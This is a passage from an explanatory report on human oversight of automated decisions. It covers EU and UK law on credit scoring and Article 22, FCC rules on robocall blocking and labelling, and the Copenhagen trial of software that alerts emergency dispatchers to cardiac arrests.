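Many real models are harder to describe because they combine many facts, and the effect of one fact can depend on the others. The CJEU said that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. But a simple list of reasons can be unreliable, as the fraud-screening experiments showed. The list could be easy to read and still not describe the procedure the model "actually applied".

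CK also had a particular reason to doubt what D&B told her. The expert thought that CK could check an explanation only if she had the formula and the method for assigning each value. The expert also wanted D&B to provide a set of comparable assessments from around the same time (at least 25, according to Richard de la Tour). A letter in plain language is easier to understand than this material, but the customer has to trust that it is true.

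The CJEU's answer partly addresses this problem. CK has separate rights to see the data that D&B used and the credit profile it produced for the phone company. If the Vienna court confirms that the real profile differed from the favourable score that D&B sent her, D&B must explain the difference. These rights would let her compare the explanation with the result, but she couldn't rerun the calculation herself.

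### Trade secrets

D&B had argued from the beginning that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot apply such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparable assessments that the expert wanted.

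This prevents a company from ending the discussion just by claiming secrecy. But a customer may still have to accept a conclusion based on evidence she can't see, like the TSB customer whose bank told only the ombudsman why it had declined the payments. The Vienna court had raised this drawback. Richard de la Tour expected few serious conflicts, since companies don't have to disclose their algorithms and can usually explain a decision without them. That seems right for the specimen letter, from which a competitor would learn very little, but it may be less true of an explanation detailed enough for the customer to verify.

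### Meaningful human involvement in the EU and the UK

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines, token approval is not enough, and the employee should have the authority and competence to change the decision. Chiodo and colleagues read the guidelines as requiring at least an endpoint action, in which a person's answer determines the result. The SCHUFA judgment also makes Article 22 harder to avoid, because the score itself can be the automated decision. A bank employee who nearly always follows the score does not take the agency's calculation outside Article 22.

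In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would make it easier for companies to justify automated credit checks, though customers could still ask for human intervention. The proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

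The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, with the main provisions in force from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

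Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. The same Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, which would not be enough on its own for a phone company.

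If a British company makes a significant decision about a customer without meaningful human involvement, it must tell her and let her comment on the decision, contest it and get a person to intervene. A person may therefore first get involved after the refusal, and only if the customer asks.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these rules in March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the draft requires a reviewer to have real authority, understand the basis for the software's output and be able to override it.

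Companies may misjudge whether they meet this standard. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment software merely supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. A phone company whose staff see a credit score and click "refuse" could make the same mistake.

The ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. A €10 phone contract is a less obvious case, but the ICO says that a decision with little effect on most people can matter a great deal to someone in a vulnerable position. The British Act does not say whether a score can itself be a decision when another company relies on it. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it. A British customer in CK's position could therefore still lack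 protection because one company calculates the score and another refuses the contract.

### The AI Act's duties for credit scoring

The GDPR regulates how companies use personal data, while the EU's AI Act regulates the AI systems themselves. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and prioritising emergency calls. The Act's introductory text explains that credit scores can determine whether people get housing, electricity or telecommunications services, so the category covers more than bank loans.

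Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

The company that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If D&B had developed its own scoring system, it would have both sets of duties. A phone company that only bought the score might argue that it was not using the system, which would again raise the question of how to divide duties between the phone company and D&B.

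Chiodo and colleagues argue that someone who can only let the software run or stop it doesn't provide the "effective" oversight the Act requires. They also criticise the law for concentrating on the last stage of a decision without saying which kinds of human involvement are good enough. Under the involved interaction they favour, the software might prompt a person to judge whether a fact is relevant before it produces a score. This could have helped with CK's contradictory results, but it would be expensive for small contracts. A ten-minute review by an employee who costs €30 an hour would cost €5, half of the first month's payment.

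These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. For credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect Article 22 or the right to an explanation, which already apply.

Some scoring systems may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Lenders have long used logistic regression to calculate credit scores, and it is disputed whether the definition covers that method. CK's right to an explanation under the GDPR doesn't depend on whether D&B used AI.

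Annex III also makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A model that estimates whether a customer will pay her phone bill can therefore be high-risk, while one that estimates whether she is using a stolen card is not, even if both use much of the same data and both lead the company to refuse her. A company that used one model for both purposes could not safely rely on the exception, because the model would still be assessing creditworthiness.

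The exception applies only to the AI Act's high-risk category. If a company automatically refuses a customer because it suspects fraud, and the refusal affects her significantly, Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply. According to the GDPR's introductory text, national law may authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud, but it must include safeguards for the customer.

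## Phone calls blocked or labelled as spam

When an American phone company blocks a call, the person being called usually doesn't know that anyone rang, and the caller may assume that nobody wanted to answer. CK, by contrast, knew that a phone company had refused her.

Many automated calls are scams, but the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* notes that many others are legal, including announcements of school closures and reminders of medical appointments. When a clinic's automated system calls to remind a patient of an appointment, the patient's phone company must decide before the phone rings whether to let the call through, add a warning such as "Spam Likely", or block it. The decision is automated, but it depends on people at several organisations and on strangers who have reported the clinic's number as spam.

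### From the clinic to the patient's phone

| Stage | What happens to the clinic's call | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The clinic's phone company attaches a digital signature | Earlier checks on who the clinic is and which numbers it may use |
| Carrying | Other companies may pass the call along | Choices of route and equipment |
| Verifying | The patient's phone company checks the signature | Nothing for the individual call |
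| Scoring | Analytics software, often from an outside company, estimates how likely the call is to be unwanted | The design of the model; spam reports from people who received earlier calls |
| Acting | The phone rings normally, rings with a warning or stays silent | The threshold; in some cases, the patient's choice to turn blocking off |
| Correcting | The patient's phone company stops treating the number as suspicious | A complaint from the clinic and a decision by the phone company |

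The signature belongs to a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which makes it harder to "spoof" a call by displaying a false number. The clinic's phone company creates a short message containing the clinic's number, the patient's number, the time and an attestation level, and signs it with a secret key. The patient's phone company checks the signature with a matching public key. There are three attestation levels:

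- A (full): the signing company knows its customer and has established that the customer may use the number.
- B (partial): it knows its customer but has not established the right to use the number.
- C (gateway): it knows only where the call entered its network, for example from a foreign phone company.

A clinic's calls from its own line should get an A. If the clinic hires a reminder service that displays the clinic's main number but uses a different phone company, the calls may get only a B, because that phone company may not know that the clinic has agreed to the use of its number. Displaying another number can be legal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, gives the example of a business that displays its main number instead of the number of the line it is calling from.

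A call with an A can still be a scam, since scammers can get numbers too. *FCC Seeks Comment On New Proposed Caller Identity Verification Requirements* (James, 2025) reports the FCC's view that the system has reduced spoofing but doesn't show people who is calling. The system also works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature. Analytics software therefore treats the signature as one piece of information among several.

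### Why a clinic can look like a scammer

The FCC lets phone companies choose their own analytics. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), a law firm, explains that the companies may use any information they consider reasonable, as long as they apply the analytics in a non-discriminatory and competitively neutral way. The FCC (2019) has suggested warning signs, including large bursts of calls, a short average call length, a low proportion of completed calls, numbers dialled in sequence and many complaints about the same line.

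Some of these signs also fit an ordinary clinic. A system that reminds 200 patients in an hour produces a burst of short calls. An FCC rule also encourages short calls. *§ 64.1200 Delivery restrictions*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations, lets healthcare providers make certain automated calls to mobile phones without prior consent, but the message must generally last no more than a minute. A clinic that follows this rule will have a lower average call duration, which is one of the suggested signs of a spammer. The FCC envisaged software that combines several signs, which should reduce such mistakes but won't help a clinic that shows more than one of them.

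Spam reports can also mislead the software. A patient may report a clinic's number because they don't recognise it. A scammer may spoof the number, and people who receive the scam calls will then complain about the clinic. The rules let a phone company rely on the displayed number when deciding whether to block a call, even if the call came from somewhere else.

A "Spam Likely" label could make the problem worse. If fewer patients answer because of it, the clinic's proportion of completed calls may fall, which could raise its score further. It is unclear how often this happens, but it would be a reason to correct labels quickly.

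A fixed rule can block the call without any score. Phone companies must block calls that display a number on a "do-not-originate" list, which can include numbers their owners use only to receive calls. If the clinic put its main number on the list and later hired a reminder service that displays it, the network would correctly block every reminder, and the mistake would be the clinic's.

The clinic's calls can also be blocked because of its phone company's conduct. If that company keeps carrying illegal calls after the FCC has told it to stop, the FCC can require the phone companies it passes calls to directly to refuse all its traffic, including calls from honest customers. The FCC first sends the company a notice with reasons, gives it at least 14 days to comply, and then gives it another chance to respond. By contrast, a clinic gets no warning before analytics software blocks its calls.

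### Protection from liability for blocking

The FCC (2020) gave phone companies a "safe harbor" from liability when they block calls based on reasonable analytics. At first this covered blocking that customers could turn off. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2021) extended it to some network-wide blocking, which customers cannot refuse. The rules in force in July 2026 kept both protections.

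| | Blocking that the patient can turn off | Blocking that the patient cannot turn off |
|---|---|---|
| Which calls the software may target | Unwanted calls | Calls in a pattern that is highly likely to be illegal |
| Human oversight | Not required | Required |
| What the phone company must tell its customers | Enough to make an informed choice | That it blocks calls in this way |
| List of blocked calls | On the patient's request | Not required |
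| Code telling the caller's side about a block | Required | Required |
| Contact point for disputes | Required | Required |

In both cases the software must consider caller ID authentication where it is available, and the phone company can't add a separate charge for blocking to the customer's bill. The company may not block calls to 911. It must also make all reasonable efforts to let through calls from emergency call centres and government emergency numbers, but clinics have no similar protection.

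The required human oversight is less than having a human in the loop, because people oversee patterns of calls and don't have to consider any individual call. Before blocking starts, the company must have a process that "reasonably determines" that the pattern is highly likely to be illegal. The rule doesn't explicitly require a person to make this determination. If a pattern wrongly includes the clinic's reminders, one mistake can stop all 200.

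The company must stop blocking the calls as soon as it has "actual knowledge" that they are likely to be lawful. This rule helps if someone tells the company about a mistake, but it gives the company little reason to look for mistakes itself. Often the clinic will have to tell the company, which it can do only if it finds out about the block.

The safe harbor covers liability under the Communications Act, the main federal law on telephone services, and under the FCC's rules. Its text does not mention claims under other laws, but a clinic would still have difficulty suing for breach of contract because it normally has no contract with the patient's phone company.

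### What the clinic and the patient can find out

A phone company that blocks a call because of analytics must immediately send a code back towards the caller, and every company along the route must pass it on. In 2025 the FCC made 603+ the only acceptable code on internet-based networks, to make mistakes easier to correct. MS Law Group, a law firm, gives 25 March 2026 as the deadline for full compliance. The firm says 603+ displays as "Network Blocked", while the older code 603 typically displays as "Decline". A clinic that saw "Decline" might reasonably have thought the patient had rejected the call.

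This can still happen. Older networks use a different code, and when that code passes back into an internet-based network, the rules allow it to become either 603+ or the old 603. The code goes back to where the call originated, so if a reminder service's computer placed the call, the clinic depends on the service to notice the code and report it.

A warning label doesn't trigger a code, because the rule covers only blocked calls. The clinic sees only that the patient did not answer. Its staff might discover the label only if they check a phone on the same network while calling it, or if a patient tells them.

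The patient can ask their phone company for a list of calls to their number that it blocked in the previous 28 days. The company must provide the list for free within three business days, with the date, time and calling number of each call. It does not have to say why it blocked a call or which analytics company supplied the score. The patient would also have to suspect that a call is missing before thinking to ask. If the appointment was the next day, the list could arrive too late.

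The right to a list of blocked calls covers only blocking programmes that customers can join or leave. Customers therefore have no right under this rule to learn which calls the company blocked without giving them a choice. That seems backwards, since customers who can't turn blocking off have more need to know what it stops. A list of suspected illegal calls might have little value to most people, but so might the list they can already get.

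### Disputes without a deadline

Every phone company that blocks calls must give a single contact point for complaints on its website and cannot charge callers for complaining in good faith. When a caller makes a credible claim that a call was wrongly blocked, the company itself decides whether it made a mistake. If it agrees that it did, it must promptly stop blocking the number unless circumstances change. A clinic whose patients use several phone companies may have to complain to each one.

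The rule requires the company to resolve disputes "pertaining to caller ID authentication information" within a reasonable time, with no fixed deadline, and to give a status update within 24 hours. Read literally, these time limits may not cover a dispute about analytics. But the order that introduced the update, in a copy from the debt collectors' trade association ACA International (2021), discusses it under the heading "Status of Call Blocking Dispute Resolution", so the FCC probably meant it to cover blocking disputes in general. Even then, a company could meet the 24-hour requirement by saying only that it is still looking into the dispute.

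The FCC requires a phone company to answer an official request to trace a suspicious call fully within 24 hours, not counting weekends and holidays. It has set no firm deadline for restoring legitimate callers who have been blocked, although tracing mainly means consulting records, while a blocking dispute calls for judgement.

The rule is less clear about labels. The contact point must also help callers harmed by "information provided by caller ID authentication", and the company must correct a "call delivery decision" that it finds inappropriate. This could cover labels based on a weak attestation level, but the rule doesn't mention labels based only on spam reports and calling patterns.

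### Callers' complaints and the phone companies' reply

The Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group, urged the FCC to settle how phone companies must notify callers about blocking. It argues that callers can use a complaints procedure only if they know that their calls are being blocked, and by whom. The new code addresses part of this concern. It does not help callers whose calls arrive with a misleading label, a problem the FCC acknowledges, according to James.

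Phone companies have argued that the benefits of call blocking justify some mistakes. Manatt's *Stakeholders Weigh In on Call Blocking* reports that AT&T, Comcast, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon supported a broad safe harbor from liability before the FCC adopted one. Verizon said that errors happened "albeit infrequently" even with the most sophisticated analytics, and that this protection would encourage companies to offer stronger blocking. The argument is reasonable, because a phone company that had to pay for every blocked reminder but paid nothing for every scam it let through would probably block too little.

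The safe harbor creates the opposite risk, that phone companies will block too many calls. They may face no penalty for doing so, but they annoy their customers if they let scam calls through. Customers can complain about those calls but can rarely complain about a reminder that was blocked. The safe harbor's conditions are supposed to correct this imbalance, but the dispute rules have no firm deadline and patients can't see some of the blocked calls.

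Speed is a better argument for blocking calls first and reviewing the blocks later. A scammer can make many calls in a few hours and then change numbers, so a person who had to approve every block would often act too late. But this doesn't justify a slow response when a blocked clinic complains, because by then the company knows who is complaining and can check the clinic's identity. Some scammers will pretend to be clinics, so the company has reason to ask for evidence, but it shouldn't leave an honest caller waiting indefinitely.

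### Missing error rates

Verizon's claim that errors are infrequent is hard to verify. The blocking rules don't require phone companies to publish how many legitimate calls they block or label, and the FCC is still working out how to measure this. In September 2026, six years after the FCC created the safe harbor, its *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) asked the public for the best sources of data on mistaken blocking. It also asked whether phone companies might be the only source for some of it, and whether other sources would be biased.

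The proposed scorecard would rate phone companies on how well they protect customers from illegal calls. Possible measures include the percentage of calls a company blocks and its false positive rate. The two figures need to appear together because a company's total of "scam calls" stopped is a count of the calls its software flagged, including any legitimate calls from clinics. As with card fraud, even a low false positive rate can produce many mistakes.

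A wrongly blocked call is harder to detect than a wrongly refused online order. A shop that refuses an order can contact the customer and find out whether it was genuine. When a phone company blocks a call, nobody hears what the caller would have said. Complaints from callers provide some evidence, but callers who don't know they were blocked won't complain. The FCC notes a similar weakness in consumer complaints about unwanted calls, since a complaint does not necessarily mean the phone company failed.

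Researchers could get better evidence by making test calls from legitimate numbers on different networks. They could also recruit customers to request their 28-day lists and then ring the numbers back, though this would miss the blocking that customers can't turn off.

An average error rate could still hide serious harm, because a phone company usually treats a number the same way on each call. If 30% of the clinic's 200 daily reminders go to customers of one company, a mistaken block stops 60 calls a day, or 300 in a working week. Those 300 calls would barely change a national total. The scorecard would be more useful if it also reported how many legitimate numbers a company had blocked and how long it took to restore them.

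### Changes under discussion in late 2026

The FCC says the scorecard will not lead to new requirements for phone companies, but other proposals would change the law. In October 2025 the FCC proposed verified caller names, clearer identification of calls from abroad, and blocking software that considers whether a call came from another country. Under the plan, a phone company that showed customers an A-level attestation would also have to show at least a verified name. Patients would be more likely to answer if they saw the clinic's name, but this would not help if the call was blocked.

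Treating foreign calls differently could create new mistakes. A clinic with an overseas call centre might get a worse score even though its calls were legitimate. The FCC also raised the possibility of banning foreign callers from displaying American numbers, which would stop the call centre from showing the number patients recognise.

None of this appears to have changed the blocking rules by late November 2026. The National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026) lists no new blocking order among the decisions from the FCC's October meeting. *FCC Proposes Tougher Robocall Blocking* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 24 November that the FCC had proposed rules to expand the use of blocking technology.

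## Software that listens to emergency calls

In Copenhagen, software has analysed emergency calls while a dispatcher was talking to the caller, and warned the dispatcher of possible cardiac arrests. The dispatcher could follow or ignore the warning. Researchers tested this arrangement in a randomised trial on live calls, so there is better evidence about it than about most decisions shared by people and machines.

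In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood and the patient is unconscious, so someone else has to make the call. Every minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021).

### From the caller's words to an alert

Police answer 112 calls in Copenhagen and transfer medical ones to a dispatcher, who is a nurse or paramedic. The dispatcher asks whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If the answers suggest a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher sends an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor, and tells the caller how to press on the patient's chest to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

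A caller's answer about breathing can mislead the dispatcher, because some patients gasp after their heart has stopped and the caller may take this for normal breathing. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English emergency calls, quotes callers who said a patient was "taking the odd breath" or "breathing on and off". Dispatchers also get little practice with cardiac arrests. In Copenhagen, these make up about 1% of emergency calls, and each of the city's 65 or so dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 a year.

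The software, from the Danish company Corti, works alongside the dispatcher in four steps:

1. A speech recognition model turns the words of both speakers into text.
2. Every second, a classifier estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far.
3. If the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.
4. The dispatcher decides what to do.

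If the caller says that the patient is unconscious, the estimated probability of cardiac arrest rises, and it rises again if the caller then mentions blue lips. The software ignores background noise because an earlier version classified the sounds of passing buses and scraping chairs as gasps. It gives no reasons for an alert and never indicates to a dispatcher that a patient is not in cardiac arrest.

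The dispatcher's questions also affect the result, since they determine much of what the caller says. Zicari and colleagues note that a dispatcher who already suspects a cardiac arrest may steer the conversation in a way that sets off the alert. The software is therefore not a fully independent second opinion.

### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the emergency service received 226,130 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The software processed only 169,049 of them because its servers were too small and sometimes went down. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. For each eligible call, a random number generator determined whether the system showed the dispatcher the alert (2,581 calls) or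 hid it (2,661 calls).

The researchers later checked these calls against Denmark's cardiac arrest register. They removed 4,283 false alerts and another 305 calls, for reasons such as CPR having started before the call. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
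| Average time until the software's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes | 0.60 |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | 0.90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |
| Average time until CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | 0.82 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect. None of these differences was statistically significant. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference in recognition, but a standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from 1.6 percentage points worse with the alert to 6.8 points better. The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit.

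The trial could not have found the benefit it was designed to detect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a ten-point improvement in recognition, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests without seeing an alert, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. The trial also did not measure survival. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have required several centres or about eight years.

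Blomberg and colleagues also compared the software with the dispatchers on all 169,049 calls, including 1,110 confirmed arrests. The software detected 85.0% of the arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. But the software wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls as arrests, compared with 0.4% for dispatchers. Because arrests are rare, only 17.8% of the calls flagged by the software were arrests, compared with 55.8% of those flagged by dispatchers. Dispatchers could see about half of the alerts, so the comparison was not entirely between software and unaided people.

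### Why better detection did not improve the joint decision

The share of arrests that dispatchers recognise with the software's help can be written as:

J = D + F × h

D is the share of arrests that dispatchers would recognise without the software. F is the share they would miss but the software would flag, and h is the proportion of those in which the alert changes the dispatcher's mind. The formula leaves out cases where the software leads a dispatcher to dismiss a correct suspicion. It does not include the software's overall detection rate, because a classifier that detected 99% of arrests would add nothing if dispatchers already recognised the same ones, or if they ignored its alerts for the rest.

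In the trial, D was about 90.5% and F about 9.5%, because the software had flagged every arrest in the comparison. A result of 93.1% implies that h was about 27%. This estimate is very uncertain, as the data are compatible with alerts helping to catch anywhere from none to somewhat more than half of the missed arrests.

The improvement was small in large part because dispatchers already did well without the alerts. They recognised 77.5% of all arrests but 90.5% of those in the group with hidden alerts, partly because the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged. Calls that were easy for the software tended to be easy for people too, since both depended on what the caller said. Blomberg and colleagues add that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and then done better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would have made the benefit of the alerts look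 smaller.

A high baseline can't explain why dispatchers missed 22 arrests with a correct alert on their screens. Late alerts are not a convincing general explanation either, because the average alert came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. The gap was 22 seconds in the group with hidden alerts, so showing the alert hardly helped dispatchers recognise arrests sooner. Some alerts for the 22 missed arrests may still have come too late, which the averages would not show.

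False alarms are a better explanation, as 82% of the alerts that dispatchers saw were false. Zicari and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may have developed alert fatigue, as the guards at the Melbourne Cricket Ground may have. But if the 2,581 alerts were spread evenly among 65 dispatchers, each would have seen about 40 in 16 months, or two or three a month, which seems too few to cause fatigue. Dispatchers would also have had little chance to learn which alerts were worth following, because only about seven of each person's 40 would have been correct.

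The alerts that mattered most were those that contradicted the dispatcher, and these were usually wrong. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest. Such dispatches would have increased by only 2.7%, which might be acceptable, but a dispatcher had good reason to doubt any single alert.

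Distrust may therefore have been justified. The trial did not measure trust as an outcome, and Zicari and colleagues offer distrust only as a hypothesis. Dispatchers were prepared through an hour-long session at a staff meeting and a one-month pilot, and Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have provided more training. Training could teach dispatchers to check each alert properly, but it would not make the alerts more accurate.

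### Trials and claims since 2021

The trial tested a model trained on calls from 2014, and speech recognition has improved since then. But there has been little comparable testing. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, and one of those was the Copenhagen trial.

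The other, by Spangler and colleagues in Sweden, concerned patients waiting for an ambulance when too few were available. Its protocol, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low-Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)* (2021), describes these patients as typically low-priority, often elderly and with non-specific symptoms. The software assessed their risks to help dispatchers decide who should get an ambulance first. Dispatchers prioritised correctly in 68.3% of these situations with the software and 62.5% without it. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

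If the Swedish benefit is real, the form of the advice may help explain it. A dispatcher with one ambulance and several waiting patients already has to rank them, and a risk score helps with that. To act on a cardiac arrest alert, however, a dispatcher often has to abandon a judgement already made.

Two later retrospective studies examined cardiac arrest software in real use. Byrsell and colleagues found that it detected 86% of arrests, in a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. A 2023 study by Blomberg and colleagues found that only 17.1% of its alerts were correct, about the same as in the trial. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. Neither study shows that the software improved dispatchers' decisions, and Lee and colleagues considered both at high risk of bias.

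In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) used past calls to explore a model for recognising strokes. In a study by Shekhar and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time about which ambulance request was most urgent in test scenarios. Of the 11 studies in the review that developed a new prediction model, none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

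Suppliers' claims have been more optimistic than the trial's results. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) repeated a claim that Corti's software could spot 95% of arrests, compared with 73% for Copenhagen's dispatchers. The trial's figures were 85.0% and 77.5%. Corti's *The NHS implements artificial intelligence to support emergency calls in Wales* refers to research showing the "potential" to cut undetected arrests by more than 40%. In the trial, the miss rate was 27% lower when dispatchers saw the alert, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

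The trial was not fully independent either, since several of its researchers worked for the emergency service that had commissioned the software. Two of them also contributed to Zicari and colleagues' assessment. The wider assessment team reproduced the trial's findings from anonymised data but could not examine the model because the supplier kept its details secret.

### AI that answers non-emergency lines

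American emergency centres have gone further on their non-emergency lines, where AI now answers the phone. The same staff often handle both kinds of call, so a question about a barking dog can keep someone from answering a 911 call.

The San Diego County Sheriff's Office introduced an AI system to answer non-emergency calls in March 2026. It asks callers what they need and transfers them to the right place, or puts them in the queue for a dispatcher if it can't tell. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports that the system diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers in its first week. The average hold time for callers who still needed a dispatcher was 128 seconds on one Tuesday, down from 211 on the same day a year earlier, but a comparison of two days isn't enough to show that the AI caused the improvement.

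Other agencies report similar results. In Sparks, Nevada, an AI assistant answered 25% of non-emergency calls in its first two weeks, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*, part of a sponsored series. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that Lake County's system handled more than 35,000 calls in six months. Norfolk, Virginia, introduced its system in September 2026. The emergency centre's manager told WTKR, in *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, that AI was handling over 40% of such calls. He expected faster emergency responses but gave no data showing that they had become faster.

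These figures come from the agencies and measure workload, not how often the AI fails to recognise an emergency, which is the most dangerous mistake it can make. Norfolk's manager estimated that the system could handle 50,000 to 60,000 calls. If it failed to recognise an emergency in one of every 10,000 calls, that would affect five or six callers.

Agencies have taken some precautions. Dispatchers in Sparks helped write the rules for transferring calls, and the department tested them for four months. FOX 9's *Anoka County AI* reports that dispatchers in Anoka County, Minnesota, check the details in transcripts of the AI's calls. These checks may catch a wrong address on a parking complaint, but they could come too late for an emergency that the AI failed to transfer.

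AI may be more useful to callers who don't speak the local language. The Sparks system works in more than 30 languages. According to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*, Salt Lake County planned to introduce a 30-language system on 4 December 2026 that would also text callers information in their own language. But the Copenhagen software was trained only on Danish calls, and it missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke another language or a strong dialect. The number of languages a supplier lists doesn't measure how accurate the software is, especially when a caller is frightened or shouting.

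People still answer 911 calls in all these places, sometimes with AI's help. Norfolk uses separate software that transcribes 911 calls live so that staff can follow them, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026).

### Who answers for an ignored or mistaken alert

The family of one of the 22 patients might ask why the dispatcher ignored a correct alert. Zicari and colleagues say the dispatcher is "always ultimately liable" and would have to give a reason. They cite no law or court ruling for this, and elsewhere in the paper they treat legal liability for ignoring an alert as an open question. Having to give a reason is closer to accountability than to liability.

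The dispatcher could reasonably point out that most alerts were false and that the software gave no explanation. But during the trial, dispatchers were supposed to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. A dispatcher who did this and got reassuring answers has a much better excuse than one who dismissed the alert.

The emergency service bears more responsibility than any one dispatcher. It commissioned the software, trained the staff and worked with the supplier to balance missed cardiac arrests against false alarms. It began using the software regularly in autumn 2020, a few months before publication of a trial that found no significant benefit. Zicari and colleagues found it unclear whether dispatchers should defer to the software or justify disagreeing with it. Blaming only the dispatcher would hold them responsible for choices the service made.

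A claim against the supplier would be difficult. The family would have to show that the software was defective or had contributed to the death, but the details they would need are proprietary. The software had also produced a correct alert. The family's best argument might be that so many false alarms had made the correct one easy to disbelieve, which would again call into question the threshold the service chose.

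If a dispatcher follows a wrong alert, the patient may come to little harm. CPR can break ribs, but a patient whose heart is beating will probably react soon after compressions begin. The greater risk is to another patient who waits longer because the ambulance has gone to a false alarm, and who might never learn the reason for the delay. The dispatcher would have followed the service's instructions, so the service should be held responsible for the result.

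Danish regulation offered limited guidance in 2021. Zicari and colleagues thought the software was very likely a medical device, but it lacked CE certification, which shows that a device meets European requirements. They did not determine whether the service had all the authorisations it needed, and it appeared to them that the Danish authorities had not yet decided how to regulate such tools. The EU AI Act's oversight duties were not yet law.

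The trial also raised the question of who should be responsible for hiding an alert. Dispatchers missed 32 cardiac arrests for which the software had raised an alert they could not see. Hiding alerts was defensible because nobody knew whether showing them would help, and the trial did not settle this. But only the dispatchers gave consent, and the regional ethics committee had waived the need for its approval. Zicari and colleagues asked whether the trial should have had a formal ethical review and some public consultation.

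Requiring dispatchers to follow every alert could save lives but would take away their control. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision, and that services record alerts, overrides and outcomes for audit. A service could also require the dispatcher to repeat the two questions after every alert and record the answers. This would take seconds and let an investigator judge the dispatcher on what the caller had said.

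When an AI answers a non-emergency line, there may be no dispatcher to question about a mistake. If the AI treats an emergency as a routine enquiry and never transfers the call, the agency that chose the system and the company that supplied it are the obvious candidates for blame. A dispatcher who helped write the transfer rules might also have contributed to the mistake without hearing the caller.

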